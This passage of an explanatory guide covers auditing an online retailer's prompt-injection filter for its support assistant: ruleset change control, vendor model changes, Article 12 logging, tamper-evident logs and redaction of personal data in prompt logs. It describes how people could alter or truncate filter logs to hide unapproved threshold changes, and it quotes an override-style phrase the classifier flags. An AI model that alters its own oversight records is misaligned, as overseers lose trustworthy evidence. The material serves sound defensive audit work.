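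Under the guidelines, auditors also look for automated remedies, including automatic adjustment of filtering thresholds. A self-adjusting filter could change its threshold many times a day, and companies will not file a ticket for each change. The approved settings should therefore be the adjustment method and the permitted range. The filter should still log every adjustment, because otherwise the assessor cannot tell which threshold applied to a prompt.

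### Changes by providers

Some changes never pass through the retailer's pipeline. If the retailer rents its classifier from a vendor, the vendor may replace the underlying model while the retailer's ruleset and hash stay the same. A prompt that scored 0.84 on Monday could score 0.76 on Tuesday and get through. The retailer's version history, though complete, would wrongly indicate that the filter had not changed.

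CCC-05 deals with contract terms that restrict changes to those the customer has explicitly authorised. Auditors check that the contract defines an authorised request and who approves it, and they search incident records for unplanned changes to the service. A small retailer may have little power to get such terms from a large model provider, but it can ask to stay on a fixed version, log any version identifier the provider returns with each answer, and subscribe to update notices. Under CCC-06, a material model update, a change in default behaviour or a security advisory should also prompt a review of the baseline.

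A provider's notices may not be enough, so the retailer could also send the classifier the same 200 test prompts every night and keep the scores. If the scores shift on a night when the retailer released nothing, the provider has probably changed something. The test can't identify the change, but the retailer can give the assessor the date of the shift and ask the provider about it.

Companies often struggle to get more than this. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on a hypothetical recruitment system that used another company's model. They found that the builder of such a system may lack the technical information to show compliance with EU law, both before and after the system goes on the market. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*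 (2026) recommend that providers keep audit evidence linking model versions and training data to the systems in use. A customer could reasonably ask for the part of that evidence covering its own service.

### Emergency changes

Staff should sometimes act before getting approval. If a new attack starts extracting customers' addresses at two in the morning, the engineer on duty should block it and seek approval afterwards. The Cloud Security Alliance accepts retroactive authorisation under CCC-08, as long as the company has defined in advance what counts as an emergency and who may approve each kind of exception.

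For each emergency change, the auditor looks for evidence that it was urgent, such as complaints or system measurements, and for an approval with a clear scope and duration. Staff should have tested the change afterwards and closed the exception when they no longer needed it. The auditor compares the list of exceptions with monitoring alerts, support tickets and incident reviews to check that it is complete.

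The time between release and approval is worth calculating for each emergency change. Approval at nine the next morning is consistent with an urgent response to the two o'clock attack, while approval six weeks later suggests that someone was tidying up the records before an audit. The number of emergencies matters too. Two in a year would be unremarkable for the retailer, but if staff classed 15 of the 24 tickets as emergencies, the ordinary approval process would hardly be operating.

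The retailer's January export listed two staff test accounts that could skip the filter until 31 January. Because expiry dates are easy to forget, the assessor should check in February, or ask for a later export, to see whether the exception ended.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

European law has adopted part of this view for some systems. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. The high-risk category includes systems for recruiting staff, but a support assistant that finds parcels would normally fall outside it. The retailer therefore has no Article 12 duty for this system, though it might have one if it bought software to rank job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

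VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists three purposes for the logs. They should help identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. A substantial modification is broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

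CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft European standard prEN 18229-1, comes closest to what advocates of evidence over time want. It explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched "the version placed on the market" and stayed within its intended purpose. An assessor could hardly do that without version identifiers. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, which would cover a nightly settings check that didn't run.

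The other relevant standard is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. VDE describes a 2025 draft that required logs to capture errors, the system's response to them, and context such as timestamps and component identifiers. Routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention could each trigger an entry. The draft imposed no fixed format, so a system could conform without recording the ruleset version in a form an assessor could use. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the AI Act.

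EN 18229-1 has not yet been published. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), lists a comment period for national standards bodies from 28 May to 27 July 2026, and CEN plans to publish the standard in May 2027. ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. Smith reported in June 2026 that it had reached its final draft. The German standards body's entry, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN), gives its number as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that publication has happened or is close, but still lists the European version as a project. Anyone citing ISO/IEC 24970 should first check its status in ISO's catalogue.

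Vendors that advertise compliance with EN 18229-1 today are referring to a draft. Even after a harmonised standard is published, the European Commission reviews it, and companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal.

Article 12 also covers only part of what the retailer's assessor needed. Automatic logs can establish that b204fa was running on 15 March, but the assessor still needs the tickets to learn why it was running and that nobody had approved it.

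### The objection of cost

Many companies will say that this is too expensive for a chatbot. They would have to maintain a version history, connect it to their tickets, add fields to every log entry and pay an assessor to review the results. A firm with one engineer may not have a second person who understands the filter well enough to approve changes.

Some of these burdens are small. A 12-character identifier in each of 1,000,000 log entries takes up about 12 megabytes. A script can match 25 releases to 24 tickets in seconds, list the empty fields and flag any approval that came after its release. In CCC-02, the Cloud Security Alliance expressly allows automated testing of the full population, which for this kind of check takes less work than a sample and gives better results. A random sample of five releases would have had a one in five chance of including the change of 9 March, and a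 sample of five tickets could not have included it because it had no ticket.

A person still has to judge whether the reasons make sense and the tests were adequate. At 15 minutes each, reading the retailer's 24 tickets would take six hours. That is reasonable if the assistant can look up customers' orders, but perhaps not if it only recommends products.

The larger burden is that the company has to start building the records before the audit period begins. If the filter overwrote a ruleset in March, nobody can recover it the following January. A company that begins keeping a history in July can still offer evidence for the second half of the year, and six months is long enough for a SOC 2 Type 2 report. A firm with a single engineer could have a manager approve the purpose of each change and use an automated test to check its effect. The manager might miss a technical mistake, but the engineer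 could no longer release an unapproved threshold to customers without anyone else knowing.

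## The view that records must be protected against alteration

The assessor's search for prompts that slipped through in March relied on log entries that the retailer had written and stored itself. If the support engineer who raised the threshold could also edit the log, she could have lowered the 41 scores before January, and the search would have found nothing. Before drawing conclusions from a record, assessors who take this view therefore want to know who could have changed it. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a community post on the European Commission's Futurium website, phrases the outsider's question as "can I believe this one without believing you."

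The assessor can start by listing everyone who can write, edit or delete entries in each log, including the administrators of the storage account and backups. At the retailer, that might be two filter engineers, a cloud administrator and the staff of a hosting company. Most of them will never alter an entry dishonestly, but a badly written clean-up script can delete a week of records by accident.

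### Hashes and hash chains

These three entries come from the filter's log for 15 March, when the unapproved threshold of 0.95 was in force:

| Entry | Time | Injection score | Outcome | Ruleset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:58 | 0.12 | Allowed | b204fa |
| 2 | 14:00 | 0.88 | Allowed | b204fa |
| 3 | 14:03 | 0.31 | Allowed | b204fa |

If somebody changes the second prompt's score to 0.48 to hide it, the entry will no longer match a hash stored beside it in the log. But anyone who can edit the entry can also compute and save a new hash. Hashing each entry separately also won't reveal a deletion if the editor removes the entry's hash too. A hash is useful only if somebody keeps a copy where the editor can't reach it.

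A hash chain makes each hash depend on the one before. If H stands for the hash function, the log stores:

- c1 = H(entry 1)
- c2 = H(c1, entry 2)
- c3 = H(c2, entry 3)

After the change to entry 2, c2 no longer matches it. If the editor replaces c2, then c3 is wrong, because the software calculated it from the old c2. Deleting entry 2, swapping two entries or inserting a false one breaks the chain in the same way. To hide the change, the editor has to recalculate every hash from the changed entry to the end. A chain therefore detects partial alterations, but it detects a complete rewrite only if an outsider holds one of the later hashes.

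Chaining records takes little computing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes an open-source Python library that chains the steps of AI-assisted work. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, against 0.24 for adding it to an ordinary list. That is 93 times as long, but at this speed the retailer's 1,000,000 prompts a year would need only about 22 seconds of computing. A forger could also use this speed to rebuild the year's chain in under a minute.

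Nakrani also tampered with newly built chains in 2,000 random trials, 500 each for editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events, and the software detected every change. As Nakrani points out, this result follows from how a chain works, so the trials mainly confirm that the code is correct. Nakrani concedes that someone who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain. The remedy is to lodge the latest hash with an outside party, which Nakrani leaves to future work.

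### Removing the last entries

The trials had no separate class for cutting off the end of a chain. If someone deletes entry 3 and c3, the first two entries still verify because nothing in them refers to the third. This is a serious gap, since a person hiding a recent mistake will often want to remove the newest entries.

*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that screens what an AI assistant sees when a user shares a screen. Its audit log uses a SHA-256 hash chain, but Negi and Beshane acknowledge that the checking function accepts a chain with its end missing, and even an empty list.

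Numbering the entries helps reveal gaps in the middle, but if the last of three entries is deleted, entries 1 and 2 still form a complete sequence. The assessor needs another source to learn that there were three. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a draft protocol for recording the decisions of AI systems, uses an independent witness who signs a statement of the chain's identity, its length, the number and hash of its last entry, and the time. If a witness signed for three entries at 14:05 and the retailer later produces two, the assessor knows that one is missing.

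Older security products already number their log entries. Keyfactor's *Integrity Protected Security Audit Log* includes a sequence number in the data it protects. Entrust's *Audit Logging* describes the logs of hardware security modules, which are devices that guard cryptographic keys. These logs follow a published internet specification for detecting missing messages.

A witness can vouch only for entries that existed when it signed. If the retailer has its witness sign at midnight each night, an engineer can still remove an afternoon's entries that evening. About 2,740 prompts arrive on an average day, so hourly signing would reduce the number exposed before each signing to about 114.

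### Merkle trees with an outside witness

A witness who holds c3 can expose a rewritten chain, but checking a single old entry against c3 means working through every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For the three entries, the software calculates:

- h1, h2 and h3, the hashes of the entries
- left = H(h1, h2)
- right = H(h3, h3), because h3 has no partner
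- root = H(left, right)

The retailer sends the root to the witness. To prove later that entry 2 was in the log, the retailer gives the assessor entry 2, h1 and the right-hand hash. The assessor hashes entry 2, combines the result with h1, and combines that with the right-hand hash. The assessor then compares the final hash with the witness's root. The assessor never sees the other two customers' entries. For a log of 1,000,000 entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

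The witness should also record the number of entries. In the example, a four-entry log in which entry 3 appears twice would have the same root as the three-entry log.

This arrangement detects any edit, deletion, insertion or reordering made after the witness receives the root. It does not detect a false entry logged before then. The retailer could also keep two versions of the log and send a different root to each of two witnesses, who would not notice unless they compared roots.

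### Write-once storage

Write-once storage instead stops people from overwriting or deleting a file until a set date. AWS recommends one of its own write-once services for agents' compliance-critical logs, and FINOS includes write-once protection for log storage in its catalogue of cloud controls. For many companies this is the easiest protection to adopt because it needs a storage setting rather than new software.

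Entries are most vulnerable before they reach the storage. If the filter's server collects entries for an hour before uploading them, someone with access to the server can change a score from 0.88 to 0.48 during that hour, and the storage will preserve the false score. An engineer could also leave the protected file alone and give the assessor an edited copy from another folder. The assessor should therefore take the log from the protected location and check when the protection began and when it ends. The end date also needs thought, because a log that nobody can erase may conflict with a duty to delete personal data.

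### Records signed inside attested hardware

Chains, trees and write-once storage all preserve whatever the software first writes. A dishonest company could run a modified filter that records 0.48 from the start. Attested hardware makes this much harder. Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave, whose contents the machine's administrator can't alter. When a program starts there, the processor computes a hash of the program's code and configuration and signs a report containing that hash. The program's own signing key is tied to the report.

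*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) sets out an auditor's checks. The auditor compares the hash in the report with the published hash of the approved program and confirms that the signing key belongs to that report. The auditor then verifies each record's signature, its place under a witnessed root, and the proof that each root extends the one before. A record that passes these checks came from the approved program and has not changed since.

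Attestation establishes which code and configuration ran, but not that the code worked as intended. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules not loaded, without any warning. Attesting the package would not have revealed this, but a ruleset hash computed from the loaded rules could have. Attestation also does not cover prompts that never passed through the enclave, and it fails if an attacker compromises the hardware or the keys its reports depend on.

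### When the system may say that a record exists

A record can also disappear in a crash. Software often hands new data to the operating system, which may hold it in memory before writing it to disk. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) examines when a system may truthfully report that it has saved evidence. If a filter releases a prompt at once and logs it in the background, a power cut can erase the only record of a decision that has already taken effect.

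Beshane's research prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, offers three modes. In buffered mode, it adds the record and returns a signed receipt marked as not durable. In the "data sync" and "full sync" modes, it returns a receipt marked as durable, and only after the operating system reports that the data is in storage. The receipt identifies the request, the record and its sequence number. Anyone who keeps the receipt can later challenge the company to produce the matching record.

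Beshane measured the cost on one Apple M4 Pro computer, using four threads and 2,048-byte prompts:

| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check without a record | Under 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Data sync | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Full sync | 16.0 ms | 244 |

More threads did not raise the synchronised rate, because the prototype saves records one at a time to keep them in order. That rate is easily enough for the retailer, whose customers send a prompt every 32 seconds on average. Full sync could process the whole year's prompts in a little over an hour. A service that handles 1,000 requests a second could not use this design as it stands.

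The prototype also groups saved records into signed batches, each with a Merkle root and a link to the previous batch. Sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. If a write fails, the prototype stops rather than leave a gap in the numbering. If a company adopted this rule, a full disk could take its assistant offline.

Beshane lists several attacks the design does not stop. An operator can restore an older, valid copy of the whole log, sign two conflicting histories, or leave out records before sealing a batch. A customer with a cryptographic receipt could expose some of these omissions, but a shop's customers are unlikely to keep one for a question about a parcel.

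### What to record about one decision

Protection is worth more when the record holds enough detail to settle a dispute. AIREP divides the evidence about a decision into four types of record. Suppose the assistant asks the order database for another customer's order, and the retailer's permission check refuses:

- A Decision record gives the input, the policy behind the decision and the directive, here to block the query.
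- A Control record reports that the permission check sent the instruction, or that the database gateway received it.
- An Execution record reports whether the gateway executed or suppressed the action, or whether the attempt failed.
- An Effect record describes what somebody observed afterwards, such as that no order data left the database, and whether the observer was independent of the system that acted.

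The separation is useful because many logs hold only the first type. A "blocked" entry records a decision, but the assessor needs evidence from the gateway to know that the query did not run. AIREP also stores separate hashes of the action that the system authorised and the action that it carried out. If the check approved a search for order 1001 and the gateway searched for order 1010, the hashes would differ.

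AIREP requires a record to name the policy behind a decision but not to preserve the exact version, so an assessor would still need the retailer's ruleset history.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a single record for each decision. The record contains the full chain of people and agents whose authority the action relied on, the decision, the policy clauses behind it, and identifiers that link it to related records. It also shows whether the network, identity, endpoint and data controls each carried out their part. Each record is signed, and a hash chain or Merkle tree connects it to the others.

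The linking identifiers let an assessor distinguish a missing record from an action that never happened. If the assistant's record refers to a database record that the retailer can't produce, the assessor knows what to ask for. Tallam tested this on 1,000 synthetic workflows. With only some of the records available, the software still produced a set of possible actions that included everything the workflow had done.

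A signature does not make a record true. Abak notes that anyone with a valid key can sign a false report or leave events out of the evidence.

### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to the strongest adversary whose tampering it would reveal. The third column applies their scale to the retailer.

| Grade | Evidence | Example | What could still go undetected |
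|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account | The assistant's summary of the requests it refused | Any alteration, including by the assistant |
| 1 | A log kept outside the AI system's control | The filter's database, which engineers can edit | Alteration by the retailer, its host or its provider |
| 2 | Signed records under a root that an outsider has witnessed | The same log with a signed nightly root | False records created before the witness received the root |
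| 3 | Records from attested hardware | A filter running in an enclave | Compromise of the enclave or of the keys behind its reports |

An audit gets the lowest grade among the records its opinion depends on. If the retailer's prompt log reached grade 2 but the assessor relied on an editable deployment record to decide which ruleset was approved, the audit would get grade 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's worked example is an AI agent that checks invoices and logs exceptions. If an operator rewrites the exception log, an auditor can't detect it at grades 0 and 1 but can at grades 2 and 3. None of the four faults in the example needed grade 3. When they added a fifth, the fabrication of records before anyone commits to them, an auditor could detect it only at grade 3. They provisionally suggest grade 1 for low-risk systems, grade 2 for high-risk ones and grade 3 where safety is critical. These thresholds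 come from reasoning about a model, not from measurements of real audits, but they suggest that most organisations would gain more by moving from grade 1 to grade 2 than by buying attested hardware.

### Integrity is not coverage

A high grade does not mean that a log is complete, a distinction Ghanem and Al-Bander sum up as "integrity is not coverage". If the retailer logged only blocked prompts and protected those entries perfectly, the log would hold 2,000 intact records and nothing about the other 998,000 prompts, including the 41 that got through in March.

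Their measurements come from Certisyn, a provider of verification infrastructure, which observed 3,413 public addresses 4,734 times in total. It excluded 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the content. For 74 of them, the tool stopped reading at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The other 8 exceeded that limit after decompression. The hash of a truncated reading is correct, and a company can sign it and have it witnessed, but it covers only the beginning of the content.

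The hashes of 298 pages changed between observations, but a check of length alone would have missed 294 of those changes because the pages had the same number of bytes as before. These are one company's measurements of web pages, so the proportions may not apply to AI logs, but the same failures could easily occur there. If the retailer exported the 54,000 prompts from the weeks of the higher threshold with a tool that stops at 50,000 rows, the file would lack about 4,000 prompts and still have a valid hash.

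As a remedy, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose attaching a declared-scope statement to every record that supports the opinion, an idea they take from Certisyn's Joel Hillier. It records whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. The retailer's might read: "Export completed. All prompts received by the input filter from 9 to 29 March. Excludes two staff test accounts, which skip the filter, and prompts left unscored because the classifier timed out." AIREP has a similar field for what a record does and does not cover.

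A record without a declared scope can support conclusions only about the items it contains. Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to give the share of important records that have a declared scope, separately from the evidence grade. The declaration is still the company's own account, so the assessor should test it, for example against the model provider's usage log.

### What current frameworks ask for

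In the April 2026 text of AIUC-1 on myctrl.tools, log integrity protection (then E015.3) was supplemental. It called for tamper-evident, independently verifiable logs in which gaps, omissions and reordering could be detected. Access controls were core, so a company could meet the core evidence requirements for logging with an access-controlled log that its administrators could edit unnoticed.

The typical evidence for E015.3 was a screenshot or documentation of a control such as write-once storage or hashing. A live test would be better. The assessor could have an administrator try to alter a harmless entry in the protected log, then alter a copy and run the verification software on it. AERF supplies a test in which changing one character of an insurance claim number makes the signature check fail.

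The AI Controls Matrix has stricter expectations for storage. Under LOG-10, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to verify that tamper-resistant or immutable storage protects audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. Auditors also check that the company keeps these records separate from operational data, that attempts to alter them trigger an alert, and that someone periodically tests the protection. LOG-02 is less strict, calling for write-once or append-only formats "where feasible", and neither control calls for an outside witness.

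LOG-06 requires a reliable time source. Auditors look for a central clock, synchronisation logs and a limit on how far each system may drift, and they check whether a system that loses synchronisation triggers an alert. A hash chain can't replace this control, because it preserves the order of entries but not their true times. If the filter's clock ran three hours slow, every entry could verify and still carry the wrong time. A witness's dated signature shows only that an entry existed by that date.

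Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require its automatic logs to be tamper-evident, as Ghanem and Al-Bander observe.

### Whether access controls are enough

Many auditors would reply that access controls and separation of duties are sufficient for most audits. If the people who change the filter can't edit its log, and the people who run the log have no stake in the filter, hiding a change takes collusion. The usual baseline control, given in Open Security Architecture's *AU-09 Protection of Audit Information*, requires organisations to prevent unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and to alert someone when they occur, but it does not require a hash chain. Missing fields and broken exports are also likely to be more common than forgery, and a hash chain would preserve those errors.

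The newer systems are mostly prototypes that only their own developers have tested. Beshane ran RuntimeGuard-AI V2 on a single computer with one simple policy, and reports that the prototype released with an earlier paper did not reproduce the performance claimed there. AIREP is experimental. Outside developers have built software that writes its records and software that checks them, but for different versions of AIREP, so nobody has yet shown that the two work together. Common formats are also at an early stage. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposed one as an internet draft in February.

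These are good reasons not to require a company to buy any of these products, but weaker reasons to do without the underlying techniques, since hash chains, numbered entries and write-once storage were in commercial use long before AI agents. There is also little separation of duties in a firm where one engineer runs both the filter and the log, and that engineer may control the system that records who opened the log.

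The retailer could reasonably copy the log continuously to write-once storage under an account that the filter engineers can't administer. Each night a script could sign the Merkle root and the number of entries and send both to an outside timestamping service. If each entry were also signed, this would bring the prompt log to grade 2 for a few days' work. An enclave would be hard to justify for an assistant that finds parcels, unless the assessor had reason to suspect the retailer was falsifying scores as it recorded them.

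## The view that logs should hold as little personal data as possible

A tamper-evident log preserves everything in it, including things customers should never have typed. Suppose one of the retailer's 2,000 blocked prompts reads, "I'm Ana Ruiz, order 482137. My eczema cream hasn't come. Ignore the last address and send it to 14 Mill Lane." The classifier wrongly classes "Ignore the last address" as an attempt to override the assistant's instructions and gives the prompt an injection score of 0.86. The filter blocks it because the score is above the 0.80 threshold.

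If the log keeps the text, it holds Ana's name, her address and a fact about her health in an entry labelled "prompt injection". Assessors and privacy officers who take this view would ask how much of that the retailer needs to show that its filter works.

Other prompts may be more sensitive. A question about whether a food is halal can reveal a customer's religion. A business buyer might paste in the specification of an unreleased product, and someone who can't log in might type their password. The label can also harm a customer, since the retailer's fraud team may hold up Ana's next order if it receives a list of accounts with blocked injection attempts.

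A central log also gathers all this in one place, where many people can often read it. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* warns that some software logs whole requests, which exposes personal data to people who can open the logging platform but have no legal right to see that data. Login tokens in the same logs can let a reader impersonate users. Attackers search logs for credentials, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *LOG-08* lists removing sensitive data from logs as a defence against this.

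### What data protection law requires

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #18* (2024) explains that the AI Act leaves the GDPR fully in force. A company that must keep automatic logs under Article 12 of the AI Act must therefore still comply with the GDPR when those logs contain personal data.

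Data minimisation means that the retailer may process only the personal data its purpose requires, so what it may log depends largely on how it words that purpose. Counting attacks requires a category and a date, but checking whether the filter blocks the right prompts requires at least some of the prompt text. "Security" is too vague a purpose to determine what belongs in the log, so an assessor should ask for a more specific one.

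Purpose limitation restricts later uses of personal data. If the retailer collected Ana's prompt to detect attacks, its marketing staff can't search the log for people with skin complaints.

The retailer also needs a legal basis. A private company will usually rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those of its customers. Under the GDPR's recitals, network and information security counts as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. To process information about health or religious belief, the company must also meet a condition from a separate list, which doesn't include a general interest in security. This is a good reason to remove the mention of eczema from the log, even if the retailer has a sound basis for keeping the rest.

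Finally, the retailer must protect whatever it keeps. The ICO's *Information security and integrity*, part of its AI audit toolkit, calls for a thorough security assessment within the data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks of using personal data). The document also lists data leakage among the AI risks to consider. An assessor should check that the retailer's analysis covers the prompt log as well as the model.

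Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe extend the principles of data minimisation, purpose limitation and security to language models and agents, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines*.

### Five ways to record Ana's prompt

The retailer could record the blocked prompt in any of the ways below. Each entry also includes the time, the outcome and the ruleset identifier.

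| Method | What the log holds | What an assessor can still test | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | The whole prompt | Whether the block was right, and whether the classifier gives the same score again | Ana's privacy, if anyone misuses or steals the log |
| Redacted text | "I'm [name], order [number]. My [health] cream hasn't come. Ignore the last address and send it to [address]." | Usually, whether the block was right | Exact rescoring, and any attack hidden in the removed words |
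| Category and score | Prompt injection, 0.86 | Whether the filter applied its threshold, and how many prompts it blocked in each category | Any way to tell that Ana wasn't an attacker |
| Keyed hash | A code computed from the prompt and a secret key | Whether the same prompt came in twice, and whether a known prompt is in the log | The meaning of the prompt, and its resemblance to others |
| Encrypted text | Text that is unreadable until somebody approves its decryption | Everything that full text allows, for the entries opened | Quick searches of the whole log, and all the text if the key is lost |

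Redaction works well for Ana's prompt because the words that triggered the filter remain, and an assessor can see that she was correcting an address. But an attacker could write an instruction where the address should go, and the redactor might remove that instruction. The filter may also score the redacted text differently from the original, so the assessor can't rely on it to reproduce the filter's decision.

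According to Cisco's *Redaction*, the DefenseClaw security tool replaces a sensitive value with a placeholder that gives the value's length and a short hash. From the placeholder, an assessor could see that a prompt had 109 characters but couldn't judge whether it was an attack.

Recording only a blocked prompt's category and score follows the usual practice for passwords. MITRE's *MID-084*, written for embedded devices, recommends logging that a user tried to sign in from a certain address, but not the password. The comparison is limited because an investigator rarely needs the password to understand a failed login but often needs the prompt to understand a block.

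A keyed hash helps when somebody already has the text. If a user complains and forwards her message, the key holder can compute its hash and find the matching entry. But changing one comma produces an unrelated hash, so an attacker who tries 300 slightly different wordings leaves 300 hashes with no visible connection.

Companies can also switch between methods. GitLab's developer guidance, *LLM logging*, puts potentially sensitive information, such as prompts, behind a setting for expanded AI logging. An assessor should ask for the history of any such setting, because the log may include prompt text for some periods and not others.

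### Guessing the text behind a hash

Some companies wrongly assume that nobody can recover text they have replaced with a plain hash, which has no secret key. A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can guess a prompt, hash the guess and compare the two hashes.

An attacker could recover the short prompt "Where is order 482137?" from its hash by guessing. The retailer's order numbers have six digits, so there are 1,000,000 possibilities, and a laptop that computes a million hashes a second can try them all in one second. The attacker doesn't know the exact wording, but could try 500 common versions, such as "where's my order" with the number at the end. Those 500 million guesses would take a little over eight minutes. The attacker can then check every entry in the log against the same list without repeating the work.

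Ana's longer message is much harder to guess. Names, phone numbers and short questions are easy to guess and common in a support log. DefenseClaw sensibly omits the hash from its placeholder for short values.

A keyed hash, also called a message authentication code (MAC), blocks this attack as long as the key stays secret, because an outsider who guesses the right prompt still can't compute the matching code. Stibbe's *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines* calls it a stronger technique than simple hashing for this reason. The key also has to be unpredictable, since an attacker could guess one such as "retailer2026". PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* reports that the European guidelines call for secrets with enough entropy (unpredictability).

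Anyone with the key can still guess prompts as quickly as before, so the retailer should store the key separately from the log and keep it from the people who read the log. An assessor can ask where the key is, who can use it and whether the system records each use.

### Why hashed prompts can remain personal data

A keyed hash is a form of pseudonymisation. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, defines this in a summary (EDPB (2025)) as replacing personal data with information that doesn't directly identify anyone. Linking that information back to a person requires something extra, such as a lookup table or a secret key. The hash is still personal data for the retailer, because the retailer has the key and its log probably also ties the entry to Ana's session.

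Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), whether data is personal depends on who holds it and on the means they are reasonably likely to use to identify people. If an independent research institute receives patient records without identifying details, the test looks at the institute's own means of identifying the patients. An agency that analyses customer records on a retailer's behalf has to treat them as personal data, because the retailer can identify the customers. An assessor who works on the retailer's instructions is in the same position as the agency, while one who decides independently how to use the data is closer to the institute.

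The retailer can't avoid its duty to inform customers by sending an assessor only hashes. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must tell people about the recipients of their data if the data was personal for that organisation when it collected it, even if the recipients can't identify anyone. The retailer's privacy notice should therefore mention assessors from the start.

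The guidelines give three criteria for testing whether data is anonymous: no record isolation, no linkage and no inference. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains isolation as singling out a record precisely enough to treat the person it describes differently. Even "prompt injection, 0.86" fails this test if it comes with Ana's session number, because the retailer could use it to suspend her account. A monthly total of blocked prompts would normally pass. Data that fails one criterion may still be anonymous, but it needs further analysis.

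These guidelines are a draft, and the consultation on them ran until 30 October 2026. The law may also change. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, EU lawmakers were still discussing GDPR changes that touched on the concept of personal data when the draft came out.

### How well redaction works

Redaction software combines several methods. Fixed patterns find text in a regular format, such as card numbers. Named entity recognition uses a model to label names and places. Both can miss a phrase such as "my husband is the vicar here", which identifies someone without naming him.

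LOG-08, the AI Controls Matrix's control on removing sensitive data from logs, sets no acceptable error rate. A vendor's accuracy figures may not help much, because software that does well on formal letters can perform poorly on misspelt chat messages in two languages. The retailer needs to measure its redactor on the kind of traffic it receives.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends planting invented sensitive data and checking whether it reaches the log. Suppose the retailer's staff send 300 invented details through the assistant and the redactor removes 291, a miss rate of 3%. If 600 of the year's 2,000 blocked prompts contain one personal detail each, about 18 details would remain in the log. Even a perfect test result would leave some doubt, because a redactor that misses 1% of details has about a 5% chance of catching all 300. The true miss rate may also be higher than the test suggests,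 because real customers write less tidily than staff composing a test. For this reason, the Alliance also recommends periodic manual reviews of the logs.

The test should also count cases where the redactor removes text that isn't personal data. A redactor that mistook "Ignore the last address" for part of an address and removed it would score very well on privacy, but it would destroy the evidence that the filter had made a mistake.

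### Inspecting logs under LOG-08

LOG-08 calls for technical measures that let customers of a service detect sensitive data in logs and either remove or tokenise it. Tokenising means replacing a value with a stand-in, usually with a separate table that links the two. That table needs strict protection because anyone who has it can recover the original values. The Cloud Security Alliance also wants software to clean data before storing it, and companies to justify the technique they choose for each type of data.

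The auditor first interviews the people responsible. The auditor then checks that the service agreement lets customers opt in, and confirms from the product description, agreement and baseline that automated safeguards exist. For customers who have opted in, the auditor then checks that the logs contain only permitted information.

The Cloud Security Alliance recognises that company policy may forbid this last step, especially for logs that customers control. In that case, "policy should be cited, and this step skipped." The auditor may also look at logs from a test environment, if there is one.

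This advice protects customers' privacy but greatly weakens the audit evidence. The earlier steps rely on interviews and documents, so an auditor who skips the last step never sees whether the redactor works. A test environment helps show that the software can remove a card number, but its settings may differ from the live system's, and customers don't type real complaints into it. The advice is also hard to reconcile with LOG-09, under which auditors sample users' interactions to check that the records are complete. A policy that rules out the last step would probably rule out this sampling too.

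A better option for many systems is for the assessor to send the live assistant a prompt containing an invented name, address and card number, then ask to see only the resulting log entry. This tests the real redactor without exposing any customer's words. The assessor can include an obvious attack so that the prompt appears in the blocked-prompt log. An assessor who still has to skip the inspection should say so in the report and draw no conclusion about whether the redactor worked on real prompts.

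AIUC-1 has included a requirement, A008, on secrets leaking into logs since 2026. Secrets such as passwords and access keys are easier to search for than health details because they often have a recognisable format or appear near a telltale word. STIG Viewer's *V-222444* (2025), a check from a US defence security guide, instructs the assessor to build search terms from the log's format. For example, searching for "username" often leads to passwords.

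The retailer could run such a search while the assessor watches and show only the number of matches for each pattern. Somebody with permission has to look at any matches, and the retailer should replace any live password or key immediately. Finding no matches is weaker evidence, because most searches would miss the password if a customer wrote "it's Biscuit99, same as always".

### Who opens the logs

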